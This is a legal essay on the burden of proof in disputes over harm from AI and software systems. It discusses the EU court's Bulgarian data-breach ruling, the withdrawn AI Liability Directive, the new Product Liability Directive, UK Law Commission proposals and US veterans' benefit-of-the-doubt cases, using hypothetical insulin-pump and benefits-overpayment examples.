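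In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that stolen personal data was on the internet. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody would misuse her data or even blackmail or kidnap her. The administrative court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures, although she could hardly have known from outside what measures it had taken.

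On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which put the burden of proof on the agency in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the rules. The Court held that this duty also applies when somebody sues for compensation. It reasoned that controllers who carry the burden have a stronger incentive to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the security was poor.

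Here, bringing the claim is enough to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Unlike the women at Danfoss, the claimant needs no statistics and no evidence about the agency's systems. She must still show that she suffered damage, though a Court press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), confirms that fear of misuse can count as damage.

The agency must then prove that its security measures were appropriate. The national court identifies how likely a breach was and how much harm it could do, then decides whether the measures suited those risks, given their cost and the technology available. It must examine what the agency did and how well the measures worked, not only what the agency intended. If the agency cannot prove that its measures were appropriate, it can still avoid liability by proving that its security failing did not cause the claimant's damage. European Law Blog (2024) stresses that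 the Court read this exemption narrowly.

The Bulgarian judges asked whether the hack by itself showed that the agency's security was inadequate. The Court ruled that it did not, so the agency did not have to prove that a break-in was impossible. The Court reasoned that the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches, not eliminate it, and that the controller must have a chance to bring evidence in its defence.

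### Counting missing logs against the operator

The Expert Group considered cases where the operator has withheld evidence or nobody recorded it. It wanted producers to build logging into their technology where the records would typically be essential for finding out what happened and the cost was proportionate. Self-driving cars would need logs because accidents are common and serious, and a recorder adds little to the price of a car. A talking doll would not need them, because its logs would have to include children's conversations.

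If the logs do not exist, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the Group proposed that the adjudicator should presume whatever the victim needed the logs to prove. In one of its examples, two self-driving cars collide at a point where they would normally exchange signals to agree which goes first, and the owner of one car is injured. The other owner refuses to release her car's data, so the court presumes that her car signalled the injured man's car to go ahead and then went first itself. She could rebut this presumption by proving otherwise, perhaps with the other car's recordings.

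This reversal is smaller than the one in the Bulgarian case because it covers only the fact that the log would have shown. Its justification depends on why the log is missing. If the operator hid the log, the adjudicator can reasonably infer that it would have hurt the operator's case, as Hay and Spier inferred from the unplayed videotape. If the software never made a log, its absence is not evidence of who was at fault in the collision. The presumption then penalizes the operator for not keeping records, and it will sometimes make a careful operator pay for an accident that its system did not cause.

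The Expert Group's report was only advice. The EU's later product liability law uses presumptions that depend on several conditions. CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* reports that a 2025 study for the European Parliament found even the updated law inadequate for opaque AI systems.

### Where national laws already reverse the burden

Wenton and Alogna (2023), in *Comparative study on the implementation into the national legislation*, compared the rules on burden of proof in Bulgaria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, commissioned the study to find out whether these countries could accept an easier burden for people made ill by industrial pollution. All six normally require claimants to prove their case, but all allow exceptions.

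Lawmakers and courts gave three main reasons for the exceptions. One was inequality between the parties, such as an employer and an employee. In Bulgaria, a worker who develops a disease on the country's list of occupational diseases need not prove that the job caused it. Another was that the claimant lacked access to the evidence, a reason Polish law also recognises. The third was scientific uncertainty. Under a French statute of 2002, if a patient has hepatitis C and had a blood transfusion that could explain it, the defendant must show that the transfusion was not the cause. Any remaining doubt favours the patient, so the statute explicitly covers cases the adjudicator cannot decide.

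Many of these exceptions do not fully reverse the burden. German environmental law presumes that an industrial plant caused an illness if the plant was capable of causing it, but the presumption disappears if the operator complied with its permits and the other rules meant to prevent such harm. The Expert Group considered a similar presumption in favour of operators of digital technology who had followed safety rules, but rejected it because the technology changes too fast for rule-makers to keep up. In discrimination cases, EU directives require the claimant to establish facts that suggest discrimination before the burden shifts to the employer, and a Sofia court refused in 2021 to shift it for someone who had not done so. The French contributor to the study described this as sharing the burden.

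None of the six country reports found that easing the burden of proof had produced a flood of lawsuits. This is moderately reassuring for discrimination and cartel cases, where the rules have operated for years. The finding means little for pollution cases, because the researchers found very few in which a court had eased the burden at all.

### Can anyone prove that an error did not happen?

The Roman jurist Paul wrote that the person who asserts something must prove it, not the person who denies it. Opponents of reversing this burden often go further and say that nobody can prove a negative, such as the absence of any bug.

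They have a point about software as a whole. To be 95% confident that its system errs in fewer than one case in 10,000, an operator would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. Even then, it would not know whether the disputed case was one of the rare errors.

But a dispute about one person rarely depends on the software as a whole. If a payroll system reports that an employee worked 30 hours in a given week, the employer can produce the signed timesheet instead of proving that the system is free of bugs. Proving that the employee worked 30 hours also proves the negative claim that the system made no error in that record. In a civil case, the operator only has to show that its figure is more likely right than wrong. In the Bulgarian case, the Court avoided the problem of proving a negative in another way, by requiring proof of appropriate security measures rather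 than proof that no breach could happen, which would have been impossible.

The objection still applies when the system's answer cannot be checked independently. If a bank's model rates an applicant as a bad risk and the bank refuses the loan, nobody will ever learn whether she would have repaid it. Neither side can prove whether the score was right, so putting the full burden of proof on the bank would overturn every refusal that an applicant disputed. The law could instead require the bank to prove that her data was accurate and that people with her score had defaulted as often as the model predicted. Both are possible to prove, but this rule would protect her less, because the bank could meet it and still have refused someone who would have repaid.

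The same trade-off applies to the Bulgarian solution. Proof of reasonable care may be a fair answer to someone claiming compensation for a hack, but it is a poor answer to someone who has received a bill, because an agency can take every reasonable precaution and still demand money they don't owe.

### Small operators, trade secrets and boxes of documents

The argument from control of evidence depends on the operator having the records. A landlord with 40 flats who pays an outside company to screen tenants may receive nothing but a score. If an applicant disputes the score, the landlord knows barely more about it than she does. Sub-postmasters likewise ran Horizon at the counter while Fujitsu kept the logs.

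The Expert Group proposed that where one party decides to use a system and another runs it in the background, strict liability should fall on whichever has more control over its risks. It also proposed that an operator who loses because the producer built in no logging should be able to recover the money from the producer. This second remedy would help a hospital or an airline more than the landlord, who might spend more on recovering the money than he lost. It also applies only where the producer failed to provide for logging. If the screening company keeps logs and refuses to share them, the landlord needs a contract that gives him access, and a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get one. It is then fairer to put the burden on the screening company, provided that the applicant can bring it into the dispute.

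Trade secrets are easier to deal with. An operator can usually prove that one decision was right from the records of that decision, without publishing its source code. If the adjudicator needs to see the inner workings, an independent expert can examine them under a duty of confidentiality. The Expert Group said that logging must respect the law on trade secrets, but it also wanted the burden to shift when a victim could not get "reasonable access". Much would therefore depend on how adjudicators read "reasonable". Supporters of reversal can let an operator keep a secret, as long as it accepts that doing so may lose it the case.

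One of the best features of full reversal is that an operator should not be able to win by burying the adjudicator in documents. Doing so would be enough to meet a burden of production, but under a burden of persuasion, a reviewer who has read all the documents and still cannot tell who is right must find against the operator. This depends on the reviewer admitting that she cannot tell, and a thick file with an expert's signature on it may persuade her when it should not. The Court of Justice held in the Bulgarian case that a court may not automatically accept an expert's report as proof that the security was appropriate and must make its own objective assessment. A judge with no training in computer security may find that very difficult.

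Reversing the burden of proof also shifts the incentive to confuse the adjudicator from the operator to the affected person, whose advocate can now win by raising technical doubts that the adjudicator cannot resolve. Full reversal works well when evidence is missing because the operator withheld it, but it helps much less when the evidence is complete and too hard to follow. In that case, an operator whose system was right can lose simply because the system is complicated.

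### What the agency would have to prove about an overpayment

In the overpayment example, full reversal would make the agency prove that the woman disputing the debt received more than the rules allowed in each period for which it claims money back. To do this, the agency would have to prove four facts.

| Fact the agency must prove | Evidence that could prove it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
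| It paid her the stated amount in each fortnight | Bank transfer records | A total produced by the system |
| She earned the stated amount in the same fortnights | Payslips or the employer's payroll file | Her yearly income divided by 26 |
| The earnings were hers | A match on name, date of birth and tax number | A probable match on name alone |
| The rules in force at the time entitled her to less than she got | A calculation that an official can redo by hand | The system's overall accuracy rate |

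The agency would not have to explain how the AI system picked her out, because the system's report would be a reason to check her payments, not proof that they were wrong. If her payslips show an overpayment in nine of thirteen fortnights, she would owe the money for those nine. If the only evidence of extra income is the system's inference, say from her spending, the agency would have to persuade the reviewer that the inference is reliable for people like her. If the reviewer could not follow the explanation, the reviewer would cancel the debt.

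An Italian court has placed a similar burden on a public authority. Wenton and Alogna describe a 2017 judgment of the court of Taranto about a local authority's order against a company over rainwater running off its yards into a park. The court set the order aside because the authority had not proved that the runoff changed the park's ecology or drainage. It held that an authority that alleges an administrative offence must prove every element of it.

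The claimant controls the evidence for some facts about benefits, such as whether she did cash work or lived with a partner. For those facts, the argument from control of evidence puts the burden on her. A workable version of the rule would therefore require her to answer the questions she can, as Lady Hale expected in *Kerr*. German judges took the same approach in 2005 to a man who blamed a nearby paint plant for his illness. The appeal court held that he could not ask for an easier burden of proof after refusing to take part in gathering the evidence. It is hard to tell whether a claimant is refusing to answer or is unable to, and Robodebt treated both the same way.

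The burden would also have to apply before the agency collects any money. In Robodebt the government's burden of proof protected very few people, because it mattered only if they appealed. In the invented example, the agency would lose all 300 unsettled cases unless it first obtained the payslips the reviewer needs to decide them.

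## The view that the burden should shift only under set conditions

A narrower rule leaves the burden of proof on the affected person and shifts it to the operator only for a technical step she has no means of proving. She must still prove what happened to her and whatever she can find out about the system. If she does, the adjudicator presumes the missing step unless the operator disproves it. Full reversal makes the operator prove even things she could easily have shown herself.

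The European Union has worked out this view in the most detail. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which tell member states what their national law must achieve. The AI Liability Directive never became law, but the new Product Liability Directive did, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) aims to give people injured through AI systems the same protection as people whose injuries involve no AI. Courts can normally follow how carelessness led to harm. When an AI system is involved, the injured person has to show how somebody's carelessness made the system behave as it did, which an outsider may be unable to do. A presumption for that step alone gives roughly equal protection, whereas fully reversing the burden of proof would leave that person better off than someone injured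 without AI.

The European Commission's choice of rebuttable presumptions was also a compromise. Its consultation in the winter of 2021–22 received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer groups and academics wanted both an easier burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. More of them, particularly the smaller ones, supported easing the burden, but they warned against shifting it completely. The European Commission chose presumptions as the least intrusive tool available and rejected full reversal because it feared that heavier liability would hold back innovation.

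### An overdose of insulin

Suppose Marta, who has diabetes, wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. An AI app on her phone reads the sensor and sets the pump's insulin dose. One night the pump delivers nine units when she needs two. Her blood sugar drops sharply, she has a seizure and breaks her wrist, and she misses six weeks of work.

Marta can use the pump's display to prove that the dose was nine units, and hospital records to prove her blood sugar level and wrist injury, but she cannot prove why the app chose that dose. She suspects that the sensor was failing and that the developer had trained the app on too few nights when a sensor was failing. The developer has the log for that night, the training data and the test results.

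The app's control of the pump matters because the European Commission meant the AI Liability Directive to leave out harm that follows from a human decision when the AI system only gave information or advice. If the app had suggested nine units and Marta had injected them herself, the directive would probably not have applied. The Commission reasoned that a court can trace such harm to a human act as easily as it could without AI. That is doubtful when a patient follows her app's advice because she has no way to check it.

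### When the developer ignores a court order

Article 3 of the proposal dealt with evidence that the operator holds. It covered only high-risk systems, a category from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act, then still a draft, puts strict duties on the makers and professional users of these systems, including record-keeping. An app that controls an insulin pump would almost certainly be high-risk, because EU law treats it as a medical device.

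Marta would first ask the developer for the records. If it refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages, if she presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The pump history and the hospital notes would probably be enough. The court could order the developer to hand over or preserve the evidence, but only as much as her claim needed, and with protection for trade secrets. It might order the log for that night and the tests with failing sensors, but not the whole model. Once she had sued, she could also get an order against someone outside the case whom the AI Act required to keep records, provided she had already made every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant.

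The developer's refusal of Marta's private request would not have affected the burden of proof. The presumption arose only if the developer was the defendant in a damages claim and disobeyed the court's order. The court would then presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if Marta had asked for the accuracy tests, the court would presume that the app was not accurate enough, though the developer could still prove otherwise.

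Article 3 concerned only the developer's fault, so the court would not presume that the inaccuracy caused the overdose or that the overdose caused her injuries.

The rule also applied only to evidence that the developer had, so a developer that never made a log could not disobey an order to produce one. The European Commission hoped that disclosure would encourage makers to keep the records that the AI Act requires. But the proposal listed the breaches that could count as a maker's fault, and failing to build in logging was not among them. Under these presumptions, a developer that kept no log could have been safer than one that kept a log and withheld it. By contrast, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had proposed in 2019 that missing logs should count against the operator.

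### The link that Article 4 would have presumed

A claim like Marta's rests on a chain. The developer did something wrong, the wrong affected what the app did, and what the app did injured her. Article 4 would have let a court presume only the middle link, between the fault and the output of the system. To get that far, Marta had to establish three things:

- The developer broke a duty that was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. She had to prove this unless the court presumed it under Article 3.
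- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the dose.
- The dose caused her injury.

The requirement about the purpose of the duty excluded paperwork breaches, so Marta could not claim for a broken wrist merely because the developer had failed to file a document with a regulator. The requirement of reasonable likelihood excluded some of the same claims. The European Commission's example was a system that caused damage outside the area to which its operator should have confined it. For an insulin app, the equivalent might be a developer that tested its app only on adults but let children use it.

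Suppose Marta proves that the training data contained almost no nights with a failing sensor, which breaches the AI Act's data quality rules. Without a presumption, she might have to prove the middle link, that the breach influenced the dose, by retraining the model on better data and running that night's readings through it to see whether the dose changed. Only the developer could realistically do this. Under Article 4, she would instead point out that the sensor was failing that night and that the training data had almost no such nights, which makes the influence reasonably likely.

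The developer could then run the comparison itself. If the retrained model also delivered nine units, the developer would have rebutted the presumption by showing that the missing data made no difference. It would also have shown that its app overdoses patients for some other reason. That might help Marta with a new claim, but she would have to prove a different breach.

Article 4 therefore left the claimant with much of the burden. She had to identify a specific legal duty and prove that somebody broke it. In a claim against a maker of high-risk AI, that meant proving a breach of technical rules about data or accuracy. If she had all the evidence but the judge could not tell whether the developer had met those rules, she would lose on fault before the presumption could apply.

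### Clinics, ordinary apps and relatives

The conditions varied with the defendant and the kind of system. "User" in the proposal generally meant a professional, such as a clinic that runs the app for its patients. The final AI Act calls such a user the "deployer".

| Defendant | Fault that the claimant had to prove | When the court presumed the link between fault and output |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a high-risk system | Breach of the AI Act's rules on data quality, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy and security, or failure to correct or recall a faulty system | Unless the maker showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link |
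| Professional user of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor or suspend the system, feeding it irrelevant data, or breaking another relevant duty | Unless the user showed the same |
| Maker or professional user of any other AI system | Breach of a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage | Only if the court found the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove |
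| Private user | Breach of a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage | Only if the person interfered materially with how the system ran, or failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so |

If Marta's clinic had ignored an instruction to check the app after fitting a new sensor, she could have relied on the presumption against the clinic. The presumption would not have applied to her husband for opening the app on her phone, but it might have if he had switched off the app's maximum dose.

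The exception for high-risk systems gave developers a reason to be open. A developer that gave Marta readable records and access to someone who could interpret them could ask the court to drop the presumption. Courts would have had to decide when expertise is "reasonably accessible" to a patient who may have no money for an expert, and the proposal gave them little guidance.

For systems that were not high-risk, Marta would have had no right to disclosure under Article 3, because the European Commission did not want to make the operators of low-risk systems keep records as if their systems were dangerous. But the court could have found her task excessively difficult without her having to explain how the system worked or why that made the task hard.

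### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does not require Marta to prove that the developer was at fault. Under Article 10 she must prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

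Software counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud programs, and the developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive does not exclude software that only advises, so Marta might also have a claim if she had injected the nine units herself on the app's recommendation. It does exclude pure information, such as the contents of an e-book.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has made her claim plausible can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This applies to every product, not just high-risk AI, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from its existing records. The defendant can also get evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for it, so the developer could ask for Marta's phone. The proportionality limits and trade secret protections resemble those in the AI Liability Directive, but the new law lets each country decide the rules for disclosure before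 a lawsuit and disclosure by third parties.

A court can also order a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Few legal rules address unreadable disclosure so directly. However, the penalty for non-disclosure refers only to the basic duty to disclose, which is in a separate paragraph from the power to demand clarity. A developer that disclosed everything in an unreadable form could therefore argue that it had not failed to disclose. Courts may reject this argument, but the rule will be much less useful if they accept it.

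The directive sets out several routes to a presumption. The defendant can rebut all of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it could arise for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer withholds the log for that night |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The app has no logging although the law requires it |
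| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | The pump delivers ninety units, many times any dose she has ever needed |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | The app overdoses patients, and her blood sugar collapsed |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Two experts disagree about whether the model was safe |

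The rule on logging closes the gap in the AI Liability Directive, but only where a law requires a log. A maker that omits a required log now faces a presumption of defect.

The malfunction rule helps less with AI than it may seem to. The drafters gave the example of an exploding glass bottle. Nobody could call a dose of nine units an obvious malfunction just by looking at it, because it might have been the right dose on another evening, after a large meal. Horizon's false shortfalls were hard to detect for the same reason.

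The dispute will be about whether the app has a defect that makes it overdose people. Once Marta proves that it does, the link to her injury is easy to show, because too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar.

The developer also has to prove any defence it relies on. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is not a defence that a later update introduced the defect if the developer controlled the update.

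### "Excessive difficulties" and a lower threshold

Article 10(4) comes closest to covering an adjudicator who has all the evidence but cannot understand it. It applies even when the defendant has disclosed what it should, but the court must find that the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Marta has to argue that the difficulties exist, but she need not prove them.

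The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and applying that standard to such cases would make the right to compensation ineffective. The directive gives no figure for "likely".

The effect of Article 10(4) depends on how high the national standard of proof is. Suppose a country's courts normally require about 90% certainty and "likely" means more than 50%. In each of 40 disputed cases, the judge puts the chance of a defect at 60%. Under the ordinary standard all 40 claimants lose, although about 24 of them had a defective product. Under Article 10(4) they all win unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption, even though about 16 of the products were sound. By the formula b/(a + b), the change is an improvement if wrongly rejecting a claim is at least two thirds as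 bad as wrongly accepting one.

In Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not", the same reading of "likely" would change very little, and the rule would help a claimant only if courts accepted a probability below 50%. The law firm Freshfields objects to "likely" because it reads the word as a lower standard than probability. It also sees a considerable risk that judges will skip the hard work of taking evidence by declaring a case too difficult for the claimant. This is a reasonable worry about a busy court, but a judge who skipped the evidence would have no way to decide whether the manufacturer had rebutted the presumption.

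One objection is that a claimant can still lose because nobody understands the evidence. If the judge cannot tell whether a defect is likely, Marta has not shown that it is, and she loses by default, as she would under the ordinary burden. But Article 10(4) lets her rely on simpler facts. She had used the same settings for two years, she ate her usual supper, the app updated itself that afternoon, and eleven other patients reported overdoses in the same week. A judge can weigh these facts without understanding the model, and together they may well make a defect likely. A patient with the only reported overdose and no recent update would have much less evidence.

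It is also unclear how strong a rebuttal must be. Suppose Marta shows that a defect is likely and the developer answers with a 300-page validation report that the judge cannot assess. The report is enough if only the burden of production has shifted, but the developer loses if the burden of persuasion has shifted too. The directive gives the defendant a right to rebut but sets no standard for the rebuttal, and its drafters described the rule as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". A right to rebut normally means proving the contrary, which would favour Marta, but national courts could differ on this.

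### A wrong bill is not a defective product

A benefits claimant whom an agency's AI system flags as overpaid cannot use any of these presumptions, because the new Product Liability Directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not create liability by themselves.

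The benefits claimant suffers a pure economic loss when she is asked for money she doesn't owe, and again when paying it makes her miss her rent. Marta can claim her lost wages because they result from her broken wrist, but the benefits claimant has no injury that caused her losses. If the demand made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim for that, but she would have to argue that the debt-calculation software was unsafe. An applicant whom a bank's model wrongly rejects is in the same position.

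The AI Liability Directive would have reached further, because it covered any kind of damage that national law compensates. It could also have covered claims against public authorities, where national law allowed them. Suppose the woman repaid a debt she never owed, lost her flat, and later sued the agency for her losses. The AI Act treats systems that authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk. If she proved that the agency had fed the system irrelevant income records, the court could have presumed that this caused the wrong figure, provided the other conditions were met.

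Even so, the proposal would have helped her only after the event. It concerned claims for damages, so it would not have settled who should win a review when nobody can tell whether the debt exists. It also would not have covered her if an official had read the AI system's report and then decided to pursue the debt, because the system would only have given advice. It excluded criminal cases, so it would not have helped a sub-postmaster facing prosecution.

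### Why the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

The proposal was on hold for most of its existence. According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, legislators suspended discussions until they had adopted the AI Act. The European Commission then revised the text to match the final Act, and the Council of the European Union circulated the new version to national governments in *AI Liability Directive* (2024).

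By then some critics wanted the proposal to go further, while others wanted no directive at all. A study that the Parliament's legal affairs committee had requested, published in September 2024, recommended widening the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and eventually replacing it with a regulation on software liability. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. In 2020 the Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, in a resolution led by Axel Voss, a German conservative who later became the member responsible for the proposal.

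On 11 February 2025 the European Commission announced in its annual work programme that it meant to withdraw the proposal. Its official reason, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a post on EAPIL's private international law blog, was that it foresaw no agreement. The Commission added that it would consider whether to make a new proposal or try a different approach.

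The announcement did not end the argument immediately. Poland, which then chaired meetings of national ministers, had expressed interest in continuing, and Voss planned to publish a draft report in June. But in May, the Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The European Commission confirmed the withdrawal at a July meeting, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025.

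The official reason for the withdrawal was a deadlock, not a finding that the presumptions would have worked badly. The deadlock is unsurprising, since consumer groups had preferred strict liability from the start and businesses had accepted an easier burden of proof without much enthusiasm. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, then gave opponents a good argument that injured people already had a remedy. The proposal can fairly be called unnecessary for Marta's claim against the developer, but much less fairly for the claims that only it would have covered.

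The new directive does not cover Marta's claim against her clinic, because it applies to manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers, and a clinic that simply uses an app is none of these. It also excludes companies that suffer losses, since only natural persons can claim, and people with purely financial losses or discrimination claims. In all these cases, the rules on proof now depend on national law or on other EU laws, such as the GDPR and the directives on discrimination. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that software sold from one business to another is also largely outside the new regime.

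National legislators can fill some of these gaps. Where the new Product Liability Directive applies, they cannot adopt stricter or looser rules, so no country can fully reverse the burden for defective products. Elsewhere they can decide what operators must prove, subject to other EU law. The European Commission had warned that without the AI Liability Directive, businesses and injured people could face 27 different sets of rules.

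### The December 2026 deadline

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Legal 500's article, published four weeks before the deadline, doesn't report how many had done so. A delay matters to people like Marta because a person normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company. Until her country passes the law, she can ask the court to read the existing rules in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to sue the state for its delay.

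By the end of 2026, the presumptions applied to almost no products, even in the countries that finished on time. Products already on the market stay under the previous directive from 1985, which contains no such presumptions. An older app would probably come under the new rules once its developer modified it substantially, and an update or the system's own continued learning can count as a modification. There will be no useful body of judgments for some years, so claims about how courts will read "excessive difficulties" or "likely" are predictions.

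### The Law Commission's proposal to share the risk

The new directive does not bind Great Britain, but Northern Ireland has to implement it, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* The Law Commission for England and Wales, whose advice led Parliament to repeal section 69, published its own proposals on 8 October 2026. According to its *Product liability* page, the consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

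Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an injured consumer need not prove fault but must prove a defect and causation. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) reports that the fault requirement was originally removed partly because injured people had difficulty with evidence. The Law Commission has concluded that this difficulty remains, particularly in complex technical cases. It suggests treating software and AI systems as products and making defects easier to prove.

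One approach to shifting the burden of proof has no equivalent in the EU. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) lists conditions that include an arguable case, facts that are not fanciful, and exceptional evidential difficulties. The defendant can then either accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, or contest the claim and take on the burden of disproving a presumed defect. The reduced damages start at 50% and can go up or down, according to Mondaq.

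Suppose Marta's losses come to £40,000. Accepting the defect would cost the developer about half that, or £20,000. Fighting would cost £10,000 in expert fees that it cannot recover, plus the full £40,000 if it loses. If the developer thinks it has a 70% chance of disproving the defect, fighting would cost it £22,000 on average, so it accepts. It would fight only if its chance were above 75%. If the claim were for £4 million and the fees £100,000, it would fight whenever its chance was above about 52.5%.

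The choice therefore leads developers to disclose evidence mainly in large cases. In small cases, even a developer that is probably right has a reason to pay half and keep its records private. Marta gets £20,000 without having to understand the model, but if the app was defective, she has lost half of what she was owed and nobody has found the fault. A developer with thousands of patients on the same version may still prefer to contest the claim, because accepting a defect for one patient could encourage the others to claim.

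Legal 500 describes the Law Commission's presumption of defect as narrower than the EU's. The Law Commission's would apply only where the defendant has an information advantage and it would be fair to shift the burden to them. The Law Commission has not proposed a presumption of causation, but it has asked for views on one. Marta could probably prove causation without one, since any doctor can explain what too much insulin does. Someone who blames a chatbot or a social media feed for a mental illness would find causation far harder to prove.

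The proposals also list several principles, any one of which would be enough to establish a defect. Mondaq's article doubts that these can operate alongside the existing test without undermining it, and points out that they would make claims easier. Some would directly reduce the technical burden. For instance, a claimant could show that the product came without adequate instructions on how to avoid a risk, or that a warning played the risk down. She could prove either from the written material that came with the app.

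Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission Consults On Proposals For Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) calls the proposals the most significant package of product liability reforms for more than 40 years. The Law Commission proposes to add kinds of damage including psychiatric harm and loss of data, but none would cover a bill for money that somebody does not owe. The benefits claimant would still need a different law in Britain, as in the EU.

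## The view that doubt should favour the affected person, at least for a time

The EU's presumptions change what an affected person has to prove. Other rules leave that burden unchanged but make the outcome more favourable to her when the adjudicator is unsure. Under some, she wins close cases, while others protect her until the dispute is settled or pay her part of her claim.

These rules are based on the idea that wrongly rejecting a person can do more harm than wrongly accepting her. People can accept this without thinking that the operator should have to prove its whole case.

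### A veteran's claim when the evidence is nearly equal

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for disabilities that their service caused or made worse. Section 5107 of Title 38 of the U.S. Code, *Claimant responsibility; benefit of the doubt*, makes the veteran responsible for presenting and supporting a claim. But subsection (b) gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt on any important issue where the positive and negative evidence is in "approximate balance". An older version of the section, reproduced on govinfo, stated that this did not shift the veteran's burden to the VA.

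A veteran with no evidence therefore still loses, but the VA has to help gather evidence, and no lawyer argues against the claim. The VA's regulation also allows veterans the benefit of the doubt when official records are missing, particularly if the injury happened in combat.

Joe Lynch, a former Marine with post-traumatic stress disorder, sought a disability rating above the 30% the VA had given him. His private examiners described worse symptoms than the VA's examiners did. He argued that the courts had come to require an exact tie in the evidence, rather than an "approximate balance," before giving veterans the benefit of the doubt. In *Lynch v. McDonough* (2021), the Federal Circuit confirmed that "nearly equal" evidence is enough. It also abandoned an earlier formula, under which the benefit-of-the-doubt rule did not apply once the preponderance of the evidence was against the veteran,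 because that wording could suggest that only exact ties counted. Under the new wording, the rule does not apply when the evidence "persuasively favors" one side. Lynch still lost, because the evidence had persuaded the VA's appeal board that he did not qualify for a higher rating.

No court has put a figure on "nearly equal". Suppose it covers all cases where the veteran's chance of being right is between 45% and 55%. The veteran then wins at 45% instead of needing more than 50%. By the formula b/(a + b), that threshold makes sense if wrongly refusing a veteran is about 1.2 times as bad as wrongly paying one. This is a mild preference, but it could decide many more cases than a rule for exact ties.

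### Four doctors and no tie

Joshua Bufkin served in the Air Force for a few months and left on a hardship discharge because of his wife's mental health. Seven years later he claimed compensation for PTSD. One VA doctor diagnosed it, but two others examined him and found that he did not meet the criteria. A fourth doctor thought he had it but accepted that others might disagree. Bufkin said the evidence for and against his claim was roughly equal.

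The Board of Veterans' Appeals disagreed. It found one of the unfavourable reports especially persuasive and noted that the doctor who had diagnosed PTSD had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It gave no weight to letters from his wife and mother, because neither had medical expertise. Weighed this way, the evidence was no longer close, so he did not get the benefit of the doubt.

In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices approved the way the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) applies the benefit-of-the-doubt rule. The VA weighs each piece of evidence and then compares the two sides as a whole. If they are nearly equal, the veteran wins. Otherwise, the side with the more persuasive evidence wins.

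In 2002, after veterans' groups complained that the specialist appeal court deferred too much to the VA, Congress told that court to "take due account" of how the VA applied the rule. Bufkin argued that the court therefore had to decide for itself whether the evidence was balanced. The majority held that this question is mainly factual, so the court can overturn the VA's answer only for clear error. This means the court must be left with a "definite and firm" belief that the VA was wrong, according to *Analysis of Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), which the law firm Bergmann & Moore wrote for people who help veterans with claims. The firm considers the ruling bad for veterans. The court can still correct a legal mistake without deferring, for instance if the VA misunderstood what "approximate balance" means.

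Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She doubted that Congress would have amended the statute only to leave everything as it was, and compared the existing review to a rubber stamp. She would have accepted the VA's findings about each doctor and let the appeal court decide afresh whether the evidence as a whole was balanced. That court is most veterans' last chance to challenge the VA's view of the facts.

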